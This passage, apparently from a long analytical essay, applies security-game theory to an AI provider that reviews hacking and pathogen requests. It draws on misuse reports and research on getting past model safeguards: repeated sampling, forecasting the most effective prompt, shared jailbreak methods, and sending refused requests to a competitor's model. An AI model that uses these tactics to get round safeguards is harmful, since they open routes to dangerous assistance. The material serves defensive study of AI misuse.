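Plans based on quantal response sometimes guarded low-reward gates too lightly. In a follow-up with 80 people and four new sets of payoffs, the plans for λ = 0.55 and 0.76 sometimes gave a gate only 5 to 17 per cent coverage because it offered attackers a reward of only 1. In two of the sets, the defender also stood to lose a lot at such a gate, and between 10 and 17 per cent of people attacked it. When a modified plan raised the coverage there to 35 per cent, nobody attacked it. People seem to be drawn to the least guarded target, even when they have little to gain.

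### Limiting the harm from a mistake

Another approach is to limit the damage from an attacker's mistakes instead of trying to predict them. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) introduced a method called MATCH, which requires that if the attacker departs from its best option, the defender's extra loss is at most β times what the attacker gives up. Small mistakes can then do only small damage. The standard plan has no such limit, so a mistake that loses the attacker nothing can still do the defender great damage.

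For the two queues, the condition is

10c − 4(1 − c) ≤ β[6(1 − c) − 2c], so c = (4 + 6β)/(14 + 8β).

When β = 0, this coverage is the maximin value of 2/7, and as β grows it approaches the equilibrium value of 0.75. When β = 1, as in the experiments, it is 5/11, or about 0.45. The provider then loses 2.18 to a thief who chooses hacking and 4.55 to one who chooses pathogen work. The difference of 2.36 equals what the second thief gives up by choosing pathogen work.

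Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with quantal response on 104 sets of payoffs, in 8,823 games played by 363 people. Earlier studies had used at most ten sets. In the 100 new sets, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in 6, with no clear difference in 52. The players' choices differed significantly from the predictions of quantal response in 83 of the 100.

One explanation is that λ was wrong, so Pita and colleagues estimated it again for 15 of the sets, using people's choices in each. Even with these new estimates, MATCH did significantly better than quantal response in 8 sets and significantly worse in none. The comparison favours MATCH, because all 15 sets came from those where it had already done better. Still, the estimates of λ ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, even though the people came from the same website and played the same game with only the payoffs changed.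 That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a λ estimated in one setting in another.

### What people look at

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the random choice of quantal response but dropped the idea that people work out expected payoffs. In their model, called SUQR, people add up the features that they can see. The score of target t is

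Û(t) = w₁x(t) + w₂R(t) + w₃P(t),

where x is its coverage, R the reward for success and P the penalty for capture, written as a negative number. The probability of choosing a target is proportional to exp(Û(t)).

Nguyen and colleagues used ten games played by 33 people to estimate weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. Coverage had the most influence, and raising it by ten percentage points deterred people as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 on a scale that runs to 10. The model fitted people's choices in 51 per cent of 100 test sets, compared with 8 per cent for ordinary quantal response.

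A thief who chose by these weights would be much worse for the provider than one who chooses by quantal response. At a hacking coverage of 0.75, the thief would respond mainly to the pathogen queue having a third as much review, and would send a pathogen request 97 per cent of the time. The provider's expected loss would be 7.3, which it could reduce to about 2.4 by lowering hacking coverage to 0.44 or 0.45. The weights come from a different game, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the lower coverage is close to what the other methods give. MATCH with β = 1 gives 0.45, COBRA with its laboratory tolerance of 2.5 and no anchoring gives 0.44, and quantal response with λ = 1 gives 0.50.

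In new experiments on 22 sets of payoffs, a plan based on SUQR did significantly better than MATCH in 13 and significantly worse in 1. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same scoring rule and a carefully chosen β, SUQR won in 5 and lost in 3, with no significant difference in the other 14. Most of the improvement therefore came from understanding what people notice, which a defender could use with either method. Neither this study nor the one that introduced MATCH tested maximin, so the only direct evidence of how maximin performs against people comes from the pirate game and the seven sets.

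In all of these games, people made unconnected choices. *A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) instead had the same people attack repeatedly over several weeks while the defender revised its plan. Existing models did not account for how people adapt after their successes and failures, and a model that did gave the defender better results. The study also found that early attacks can be a poor guide to later ones, even when there are many of them, because people have faced only some of the possible combinations of risk and reward by then.

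### Insurance against the wrong model

A defender who doubts any particular model of human error might still plan for attackers to make some mistakes. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) examines this idea for cyber deception, where a defender places decoys on a network and hopes that intruders attack them. Its main example has 16 machines with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Some machines are copies of each other, as a company's backup servers would be.

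The standard plan made five of these machines equally good targets for the attacker, with a predicted payoff of −76.92 for the defender. Against simulated attackers who followed quantal response, the defender's payoff was between −77.41 and −77.45. Rahman and colleagues then tested plans that assumed quantal response, combining six assumed values of λ with six true ones. All 36 combinations beat the standard plan, by 0.03 to 0.49, as did all 108 combinations in three other versions of the game. The two kinds of plan protected nearly the same machines in nearly the same proportions. The standard plan fell short because it assumed that attackers would choose whichever of the five machines was best for the defender, while the simulated attackers divided their attacks evenly among them.

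They prove in general that if the defender keeps to its equilibrium plan while λ grows without limit, its payoff approaches the average over the tied targets rather than the best of them. This is why the provider with a coverage of 0.75 loses 4.25 even to a nearly perfect thief. The usual remedy, moving slightly off the tie, requires a margin proportional to 1/λ. For the thief to choose hacking 95 per cent of the time, its payoff from hacking must be higher by 2.94/λ. The provider can achieve this by lowering coverage to 0.71 at λ = 10, but must lower it to 0.38 at λ = 1.

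Rahman and colleagues tested what happens when the model itself is wrong. They ran a single plan, built for λ = 2, against 18 simulated attackers, some of whom followed quite different rules. It did better than the standard plan against 12 of them, roughly the same against 2, and worse against 4, by 0.12 to 0.24. Those 4 attackers all put most or all of their weight on the single best target.

The gains in the main example are small, at most 0.49 on a loss of about 77. The larger figures in the paper's abstract, 46 to 175 per cent, come from separate runs with payoffs on a different scale. In another version of the game, however, the tied targets differed greatly in value to the defender, and the standard plan got about −80 instead of the predicted −63.1. The two-queue game is more like that version. In the two-queue game, the insurance of planning for λ = 1 also raises the provider's loss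 to a perfect thief from 1 to 2.

No human took part in these simulations. They are good evidence that a plan that allows for some attacker error still works when the defender guesses wrong about the kind of error, but a defender can't use them to estimate how often real intruders err.

### Volunteers and attackers

A system that schedules port patrols already uses quantal response, but the people in the experiments differ from real attackers in ways that matter. In the seven-set experiment, the workers played 40 games in an average of 28 minutes, or about 40 seconds a decision, and earned an average bonus of $1.45. Someone who risks prison would probably think for longer. But the workers could also see every reward, penalty and probability, while real attackers have to guess at all three. More care would raise λ and poorer information would lower it, so the laboratory estimates could be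 too high or too low.

The experimenters also set the payoffs, so the results can't show whether a defender has correctly guessed what an attacker wants. And the volunteers had to attack something, whereas a real attacker who dislikes the odds can decide not to attack.

Yang and colleagues accept that neither the conditions nor the population matches real security. They suggest that a defender start with settings close to the standard equilibrium and adjust them as evidence comes in. In games like the two queues, starting there is risky because a mistake by the attacker does the most damage near that equilibrium.

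Nguyen and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test on professionals, an experiment with serving and former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit. These experts chose more rationally than the Turk workers. The SUQR plan, with weights learned from ordinary volunteers, still significantly outperformed the standard plan against them and, to a more limited extent, outperformed MATCH. Expertise evidently reduces mistakes without eliminating them, at least among analysts playing a game for an afternoon.

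### Three kinds of AI misuser

How well these results apply to an AI provider depends on who is sending the requests. For impulsive users, past logs remain a better guide than a game. The experiments don't cover these users, because every volunteer had a list of options and was trying to earn money from it. Setting λ = 0 would not model them correctly either, since a random chooser would send half of all requests to the pathogen queue, while an impulsive user asks about whatever prompted the impulse.

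Other users keep trying without much of a plan. Quantal response is a plausible model of each attempt, but even a small chance of success per attempt can become large over many attempts. With λ = 1 and a hacking coverage of 0.50, the thief sends a pathogen request 12 per cent of the time, and half of those requests escape review. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one pathogen request gets through is 46 per cent, compared with less than 7 per cent under the maximin plan. A provider that expects many retries should therefore protect the pathogen queue more heavily than it would against a single attempt, or close accounts quickly enough to prevent the retries. The repeated games of Kar and colleagues are the closest match to this kind of user, though their players attacked over weeks and a chatbot user can try again in seconds.

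Professionals probably have a higher λ. Rahman and colleagues suggest low values for opportunists and automated scanners and high ones for people who have picked a particular victim, but they don't estimate either from real intrusions. A professional attacking an AI service can also run thousands of test requests and drop whatever fails, which the Israeli experts could not do. Software that tries every option can find the best one without good judgement, so a provider can't count on attackers making the mistakes that these experiments recorded.

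## One attacker type, several types and many attackers at once

The provider with two queues has planned for a thief who prefers help with hacking to help with pathogens. There may also be a group that wants help with pathogens and has no use for hacking. Let q be the probability that the next attacker belongs to this group, and 1 − q the probability that the attacker is a thief.

### Adding a second type

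The group sends a pathogen request whatever the schedule, because nothing else is worth anything to it. If the hacking coverage is c, that request gets through with probability c and the provider expects to lose 10c. The thief still chooses hacking as long as c is no higher than 0.75. Up to that point, the provider's expected loss is

(1 − q) · 4(1 − c) + q · 10c = 4(1 − q) − (4 − 14q)c.

At c = 0.75 this comes to 1 + 6.5q. A provider that left the group off its list still expects to lose 1, but it loses 1.65 if one attacker in ten belongs to the group.

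A Bayesian Stackelberg game corrects this by including q in the calculation. When q is below 2/7, the loss falls as c rises, so the best coverage is still 0.75. When q is above 2/7, the loss rises with c, so the best coverage drops straight from 0.75 to 0 and the reviewer stays on the pathogen queue all the time.

| Probability q of the pathogen group | Loss at c = 0.75 | Loss at c = 0 | Loss under maximin (c = 2/7) |
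|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| 0.10 | 1.65 | 3.60 | 2.86 |
| 0.28 | 2.82 | 2.88 | 2.86 |
| 0.29 | 2.89 | 2.84 | 2.86 |
| 0.50 | 4.25 | 2.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 7.50 | 0 | 2.86 |

A provider whose estimate of q moves from 28 to 29 per cent should therefore stop reviewing hacking requests. Choosing the wrong plan this close to 2/7, the worst value of q for the provider, adds only about 0.05 to the expected loss. A larger error can add much more. If the provider estimates q at 10 per cent and the true value is 50 per cent, its expected loss is 4.25 rather than 2.

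The best plan changes at a much lower q if pathogen requests do more harm. If an unreviewed pathogen request causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, the change comes at q = 4/1,004, or about 0.4 per cent. To choose the best plan, the provider would then have to know whether the group makes up three or five of every thousand attackers.

### Types that are not on the list

A defender can revise its probabilities as evidence comes in, but only for the attacker types it has thought of. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for networks of small power sources. The operator updates its beliefs about whether it faces an attacker who feeds in false data, one who intercepts and alters messages, or no attacker at all. The paper also mentions attacks that block messages, but doesn't include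 them as a type. Under Bayes' rule, a type that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the defender sees. An AI provider that lists only thieves as attackers would therefore have to interpret every pathogen request as a thief's mistake.

A new type of attacker may also want something the defender isn't protecting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes new categories of misuser, including people developing software for missiles, armed drones and other conventional weapons. Suppose the provider in the example has no queue for weapons requests, and one such request would cause a loss of 6. The provider then loses 6 under any schedule for the other two queues, including the maximin plan, whose limit of 2.86 applies only to the queues in the model. If the model includes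 a weapons queue, the lowest loss the provider can guarantee is 3.87. The reviewer then spends 61 per cent of the time on pathogen requests, 35 per cent on weapons and 3 per cent on hacking.

A longer list of types also makes the game harder to solve. The simplest method checks every combination of targets the types might choose. With 10 targets, there are 100,000 combinations for 5 types and 10 billion for 10. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that the general problem is NP-hard, and in many cases even finding a plan close to the best one is hard. Pita and colleagues could still solve the games they needed for Los Angeles airport, using an algorithm that handles each type separately. A provider with two queues and two types has only four combinations to check, so the probabilities are a much bigger problem than the computation.

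### Who misuses AI

Much of the public evidence about which attacker types belong on the list comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. One of Anthropic's cases was a Russian espionage operation against Ukrainian and other European governments. Another involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. A French-speaking hacktivist worked alone and used stolen access keys to attack political parties and news media. Two of the Chinese-speaking operators behind a campaign against about fifty organisations were undergraduates.

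OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people who posed as Americans on social media to complain about data centres. They probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers fraud networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes fraudsters who used a fake dating agency to target young men in Indonesia.

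Few of these people fit either type in the two-queue game. A fraudster who wants a love letter translated, for example, fits neither. The closest match to the pathogen group is a set of five biology cases, but Anthropic describes the people in them as working scientists and doesn't claim they intended harm. One of them used Claude, Anthropic's model, to draft a grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The same findings could help someone weaken or strengthen such a virus. Even a complete record of requests therefore wouldn't give the provider a value for q, because the provider would still have to judge why each person wanted the answer.

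Classifying attackers by ability is no easier. In their airport example, Pita and colleagues distinguish a well-financed, hard-core adversary from an amateur. Anthropic reports that this distinction is breaking down in hacking, where individuals now sustain campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. An amateur's payoffs can therefore change without any change in their goals.

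*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closest to a count. It studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each from 0 to 100 for the risk that AI assistance created. The share with a score of medium or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The paper acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise. Either way, a company that had set its probabilities from the first six months of bans would have predicted the next six poorly.

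### Why banned accounts are a biased sample

If those 832 accounts were a random sample of attackers, they would be enough to estimate a share near 2/7 to within about 3 percentage points. But a company can count only the attackers it catches, and it doesn't catch every type equally often.

The provider's own schedule creates such a bias. At a hacking coverage of 0.75, the reviewer catches three-quarters of the thieves and a quarter of the pathogen group. If 40 of every 100 attackers belong to the group, the provider bans 45 thieves and 10 members of the group. The group then makes up 18 per cent of bans, which is below 2/7, so the provider keeps its plan and loses 3.6 per attack. It would lose 2.4 if the reviewer were always on the pathogen queue. The group's share of bans would stay below 2/7, and the provider would keep the wrong plan, until the group made up about 55 per cent of attackers.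 If the provider switched to reviewing only pathogen requests, every ban would be for a pathogen request, and the new plan would look just as well supported.

In the game, the provider can correct for this as long as it reviews each queue some of the time. Dividing 45 by 0.75 and 10 by 0.25 gives the true numbers, 60 and 40. A real company would need to know what share of each type its detectors catch, and it can't learn that from the attackers it catches.

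Detection probably catches careless attackers more often than careful ones. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated actors, since more capable ones present their work as legitimate research. Guru and colleagues found that the riskiest actors often used ordinary types and numbers of hacking techniques. They also chose their 832 accounts from a larger set because these had left enough detail to analyse. Published case studies have a different bias. Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable or new, and it says that they "aren't typical misuse". Someone estimating q from both kinds of evidence wouldn't know whether to adjust the estimate up or down.

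Company rules also affect who appears in the reports. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China, so either company can ban a user there whatever the user asks for. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers have no account to ban, and OpenAI notes that one Chinese strategy for online influence emphasises such models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may also use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. Each company then sees only some of the work.

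Accounts also do not always correspond one-to-one with attackers. The smallpox-family grant application came from a reseller's account with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A Russian team developing software for attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. A monitoring system that assigned each account a single type would misclassify the reseller's account and would probably classify most of the drone team's accounts as innocent.

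### Attackers who do not have to choose

Even a correct list with correct probabilities describes an attacker who strikes once. That is a reasonable assumption for a bomb at an airport, but a request to a language model costs almost nothing. A thief can send a hacking request and a pathogen request on the same day, and one of them will reach a queue that nobody is reviewing. The provider's expected loss is then

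4(1 − c) + 10c = 4 + 6c,

or 8.5 at a coverage of 0.75. The equilibrium plan worked by making hacking slightly more attractive than pathogen work, which has no effect on someone who can have both. The best the provider can do is keep its reviewer on the pathogen queue and lose 4. In the random games of Korzhyk and colleagues, Stackelberg and Nash plans also came into conflict much more often when the attacker could strike several targets.

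Several attackers who each strike once are easier to plan for. If the losses they cause add up, the provider can treat q as the group's share of all attacks and use the Bayesian plan. This assumes coverage stays the same however many requests arrive. A reviewer who has time to read 75 hacking requests covers three-quarters of 100 requests but only a quarter of 300, so attackers can reduce coverage by sending more.

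The expected loss per request understates the damage from retries. Under the maximin plan, a pathogen request escapes review with probability 2/7, so a pathogen attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If an attacker needs only one success, and attackers of either kind can try ten times, the provider can't guarantee a loss much below 4. It can guarantee a loss of 4 without randomising, by always reviewing the pathogen queue.

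A model's built-in safeguards may fail far less often than a reviewer who is away part of the time, but attackers can also make far more attempts on them. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one success in 100,000 attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.63.

The average number of successes is 1, but some series of attempts produce several successes and others none.

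Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that repeating a request is enough to produce rare failures. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, without any trick to get around the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the likeliest next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it chose its words with some randomness and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. Two of the models changed places in the safety ranking after about 1,000 tries per request, so a test with only a few tries may not identify the safer model.

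### Forecasting the most effective prompt

An average success rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every prompt has that chance of working, or that one prompt in 100,000 always works and the rest never do. In both cases, someone who tries 100,000 prompts at random has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. But in the second case, a prompt that succeeds will work again, and other people can use it.

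Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how effective the best prompt in a large set will be by testing a much smaller set. They use p for the probability that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour, and measure it even for prompts that almost always fail. They then turn each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then approximately

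log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the small set. The highest score among n prompts should be roughly the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. They therefore set S(ψ) to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert the result back into a probability.

Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 10⁸ tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 10⁶. The exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the method predicts that it will fall by another quarter each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. The best of 10,000 prompts should then work about once in 32,000 tries, and the best of 100,000 about once in 2,400. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably have seen no failures.

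The main test used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. Jones and colleagues used results from 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the numbers of prompts they tried, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but ignores other wordings of that answer. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work in more than half of tries 75 per cent of the time.

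A tenfold error in a forecast can greatly change the estimated risk from repeated attempts. If the forecast for a prompt is 1 in 100,000 and an attacker repeats it 100,000 times, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent if the forecast is right. It is about 10 per cent if the true probability is a tenth of the forecast, and nearly 100 per cent if it is ten times the forecast.

The tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while people send deployed models billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the method also assumes that later prompts resemble the ones in the test set and that attackers don't adapt. It therefore forecasts what a large crowd will find by chance. An attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the prompt could do much better than the forecast.

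### Shared methods

If attackers share what they find, the best attacker matters more than the average one. Suppose 999 of 1,000 attackers each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a method that works, and the other, an expert, has a 50% chance. The average chance is about 1 in 2,000. If they keep their methods to themselves, the expected number of successful attackers is 0.51. If anyone who succeeds publishes a method that works for everybody, the expected number rises to about 505. A Bayesian game with one attack would give the expert a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the expert would have almost no influence on the defender's plan.

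Something like this seems to have happened in hacking. The riskiest actor in the study by Guru and colleagues was a suspected state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. It scored 100, against an average of 46.8, because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack with little human direction. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that this approach had spread to every class of actor it investigated, and that anyone could download software that reproduced much of the approach. But a company can also find a published method, and one repair may then stop every attacker who relies on it.

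One company's repair doesn't protect the others. *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, 2018) studies defenders who guard the same targets against one attacker but value those targets differently, such as countries whose patrols share international waters. A defender can gain by leaving a target it cares less about slightly more exposed, so that the attacker goes there. There may therefore be no set of plans that every defender wants to keep. Under mild assumptions, though, there is always a set in which no defender can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its own plan. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest, since a company that hardens its own model may send attackers to a competitor.

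Extra defenders also help less in AI than they do on patrol. If two patrols each independently cover a target half the time, at least one is there 75 per cent of the time, and either can stop the attack. But a person whose request one AI company refuses can take it to another. If two companies each independently stop half of such requests, they stop only 25 per cent of the people who try both. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, the developer of a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers built a mechanism that automatically sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days.

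## Attacker models learned from data

A defender that doubts its model of the attacker can try to learn a better one from the attacks. If the provider varies how often it reviews each queue and records which queue the attacker then picks, each choice reveals something about what the attacker wants.

### Inferring payoffs from attacks

Suppose the provider knows it faces the same thief every day but doesn't know the thief's payoffs. The provider only needs to find the switching point, which is the hacking coverage above which the thief turns to pathogen requests (0.75 if the thief's gains are 6 and 2). It can start with the range from the maximin coverage of 2/7 to full coverage, test the midpoint, and halve the range after each attack.

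| Test | Hacking coverage | Thief's choice | Provider's expected loss | Remaining range for the switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.643 | hacking | 1.43 | 0.643 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.821 | pathogen | 8.21 | 0.643 to 0.821 |
| 3 | 0.732 | hacking | 1.07 | 0.732 to 0.821 |
| 4 | 0.777 | pathogen | 7.77 | 0.732 to 0.777 |
| 5 | 0.754 | pathogen | 7.54 | 0.732 to 0.754 |
| 6 | 0.743 | hacking | 1.03 | 0.743 to 0.754 |

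The provider can now stay at 0.743 and lose 1.03 per attack. It loses 27.1 over the six tests, compared with 17.1 under the maximin plan, and recovers the difference within six more attacks. If a missed pathogen request meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, the provider would need nearly 800 more attacks to recover the difference from the same tests.

*Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) describes a more extreme case. The defender could learn which of two equally likely attacker types it faces by playing the right schedule for a single round. But one of those types would respond by attacking a target so valuable that the expected loss exceeds anything the defender could gain in the remaining rounds, so the defender does better never to learn the type.

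Games with many targets need a more efficient search. An early method by Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009) recovers the attacker's payoffs, but the number of attacks it needs can grow exponentially with the size of a security game. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) reduced this to a polynomial number. Its method searches directly for the best schedule that still leads the attacker to a given target, without recovering the payoffs, and tests each candidate by checking whether the attacker attacks that target. It leaves targets unprotected until they are attacked, because guarding a target that the attacker ignores even as the others become better protected would waste resources. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of attacks needed for n targets from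 the order of n³ to roughly n.

These methods need a single attacker with fixed payoffs who learns of each new schedule before acting. The 2009 and 2014 methods also need that attacker to choose the best response every time. And the defender has to see which target the attacker chose, even when no guard was there.

### Regret

If the attackers keep changing, there is no single set of payoffs to find, so the usual goal is to keep regret low. Regret is the defender's total loss minus what it would have lost in total under the best single schedule, chosen with hindsight.

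Suppose 90 thieves and 10 members of the pathogen group attack the provider in an unknown order. The best single schedule has a hacking coverage of 0.75 and loses 165 in total. A provider that used the maximin plan throughout would lose about 286, so its regret would be 121, or 1.21 per attack. A no-regret method is one whose average regret per attack falls towards zero as attacks accumulate. Losses can still be large under such a method. If 28 per cent of the attackers belonged to the pathogen group, even a provider with zero regret would lose 2.82 per attack, hardly less than under maximin.

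*Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) gives no-regret methods for security games in which an adversary picks the order of the attackers. If the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, total regret over T attacks grows in proportion to √T. If the defender sees only which target was attacked, it grows in proportion to T^(2/3). Cutting average regret to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many attacks in the first case and 1,000 times as many in the second.

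Both methods start from a complete list of attacker types and their payoffs. Balcan and colleagues prove that without a limit on the possible types, regret can stay as high as half a unit per attack however long the game runs, even if the defender learns every attacker's type. In their example, each attacker does no harm if coverage falls within a window, and each new window is half of the previous one. The defender has to guess which half and is wrong half the time. In hindsight, one schedule lies inside every window and would have prevented every loss.

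Limiting the attacker to a few types doesn't help enough if their payoffs are unknown. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi et al., 2026) studies a defender that knows neither the payoffs nor how common each type is. If the defender sees only the attacks, then in some games with a small, fixed number of types and actions, the regret of any method grows exponentially with the number of digits needed to write down the payoffs. For payoffs stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers, the regret is on the order of 2⁶⁴. The good schedules can occupy a tiny region, and every schedule outside it produces the same response, so the defender can't tell where to look. If the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, the paper's method reduces the growth of regret to roughly √T over T rounds, but an AI provider sees a request and has to guess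 the type.

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) extends regret guarantees to several attackers at once, each of whom can strike several targets. The number of attackers, their types and their attack intensity (how many targets each one strikes) can all change from round to round. Regret still grows only with √T, even if the defender sees only the total number of attacks on each target, and the paper proves that no method can improve on that rate. This covers the thief who sends a hacking request and a pathogen request on the same day, a case the basic game could not handle.

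The guarantee requires the defender to know every type's payoffs and the maximum number and intensity of attackers. It also takes a lot of data. With one attacker per round, two types and at most two targets each, the bound for a defender that learns the types is 8√(6T) after T rounds. When each round's payoff lies between −2 and 2, this is 1.96 per round after 100 rounds and 0.2 after 10,000.

Chen and colleagues also warn against learning by always using the schedule that would have been best so far. In the two-queue game, that schedule's hacking coverage drops from 0.75 to 0 when the pathogen group's share of past attacks passes 2/7. An opponent who knows this can send a member of the group whenever coverage is 0.75, for a loss of 7.5, and a thief whenever it is 0, for a loss of 4. The share then stays near 2/7, and the provider loses 5 per attack, compared with 2.86 under the best fixed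 schedule, however much data it collects. Adding random noise to the counts of past attacks before choosing a schedule solves this, because nobody can then predict the switch.

### Attackers who act a part

When a defender learns from attacks, attackers have a reason to change what they do while the defender is watching. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) conclude that an attacker who knows its choices will determine the future schedule can do no better than to make the defender learn the maximin strategy, which the defender could have calculated without any data.

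The two-queue game shows why. Whatever type the provider thinks it has found, it never chooses a schedule that it expects to be worse than maximin, so its expected loss is at most 2.86. If the thief sends hacking requests, that loss is 4(1 − c), where c is hacking coverage, so c is at least 2/7 and the thief gains at most 6 × 5/7 = 4.29. If the thief sends pathogen requests, the loss is 10c, so c is at most 2/7 and the thief gains at most 0.57. The thief can therefore gain at most 4.29, which is what it gets from hacking when the provider uses the maximin plan.

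To bring this about, the thief acts as if hacking were worth 4 to it and pathogen work 10, which are the provider's own losses from each. In the six-test search, it would send a pathogen request every time. The provider would conclude that the switching point is close to 2/7 and set its coverage there. The thief would then go back to hacking, which is consistent with the values it has been pretending to have. The pretence lowers the thief's total gain during the tests by about 5.2, but it then gains 4.29 per attack instead of about 1.5, so it makes up the loss after two attacks. The provider loses 24.2 during the tests, 7 more than if it had used the maximin plan from the start.

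Gan and colleagues prove the result for security games in which any guard can protect any target. If the defender's maximin strategy gives every target some protection but none full protection, every optimal lie leads the defender to play that strategy, and pretending to have payoffs exactly opposite to the defender's is always one such lie. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) notes that the theorem doesn't carry over to all Stackelberg games. The theorem also leaves out what both sides gain and lose during the learning phase, and it assumes that the attacker keeps acting on the false payoffs afterwards.

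### A policy committed to in advance

The lie works because the provider always responds in the same way to what it has learned. Gan and colleagues propose that the defender instead commit to a policy, a rule that fixes in advance which schedule it will use for each type it might learn about and which target it will steer that type towards.

Suppose the only possible types are the thief and an attacker whose gains are 4 and 10. If the provider learns that it faces the thief, it uses a coverage of 0.75 as before. If it learns that it faces the other type, it sets coverage slightly above 2/7, so that this attacker strictly prefers the pathogen queue. The provider still loses about 2.86 to a real attacker of that type. But a thief pretending to be that type would now have to send pathogen requests and would gain only 0.57, so it does better to be honest and gain 1.5.

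A longer list of attacker types makes this harder. If some attackers value both requests equally, the provider would normally use a coverage of 0.5 against them and lose 2. A thief that imitates them gains 3, twice what it gains by being honest. The provider can prevent this imitation by steering attackers who appear to value both requests equally to the pathogen queue, but then it loses at least 5 to those who really do. Otherwise, it loses at least 2 to the thief.

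For a finite list of types, Gan and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds the policy with the best worst-case ratio between the defender's payoff and what it would get from honest attackers. In their random games, ignoring manipulation did little harm unless the list included an attacker whose payoffs were exactly opposite to the defender's. In that case the defender did much worse, and the optimal policy recovered most of the loss. For unknown types, they offer a simpler rule that randomises over the tied targets, so that an impostor can't be sure of getting the one it wants.

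The optimal policy depends on a correct list of attacker types, and on attackers knowing the policy and believing that the defender will keep to it. No policy can get the defender more than the maximin payoff against an attacker whose aims are the opposite of the defender's.

### Partial deception and patience

A single attacker often makes only some of the recorded attacks. In *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, Butler, Nguyen and Sinha study a defender that fits one quantal response model to a whole population, while one rational attacker adds misleading attacks. Suppose the provider sees 100 requests from people with λ = 1 at a hacking coverage of 0.50. About 12 of the requests would be for pathogen work. If a thief adds 20 more pathogen requests, the provider will estimate λ at about 0.5 and lower its hacking coverage to 0.41. The thief's expected gain from each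 later hacking request then rises from 3 to about 3.5.

In Butler and colleagues' method, the defender finds every true λ that could have led a deceptive attacker to produce the observed estimate, then chooses the schedule with the best worst-case result over that range. In their simulations this helped the defender a great deal, especially when much of the data was false. But the defender has to know the attackers' payoffs and what share of the attacks is deceptive. The method also assumes that the deceiver expects the defender to trust the data, so a deceiver who anticipates the correction could defeat it.

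Another defence is to learn slowly. Haghtalab and colleagues consider an attacker who values a payoff one round from now at a fraction γ of the same payoff today. If the defender waits D rounds before using what it has learned, the attacker will give up at most

ε = γ^D / (1 − γ)

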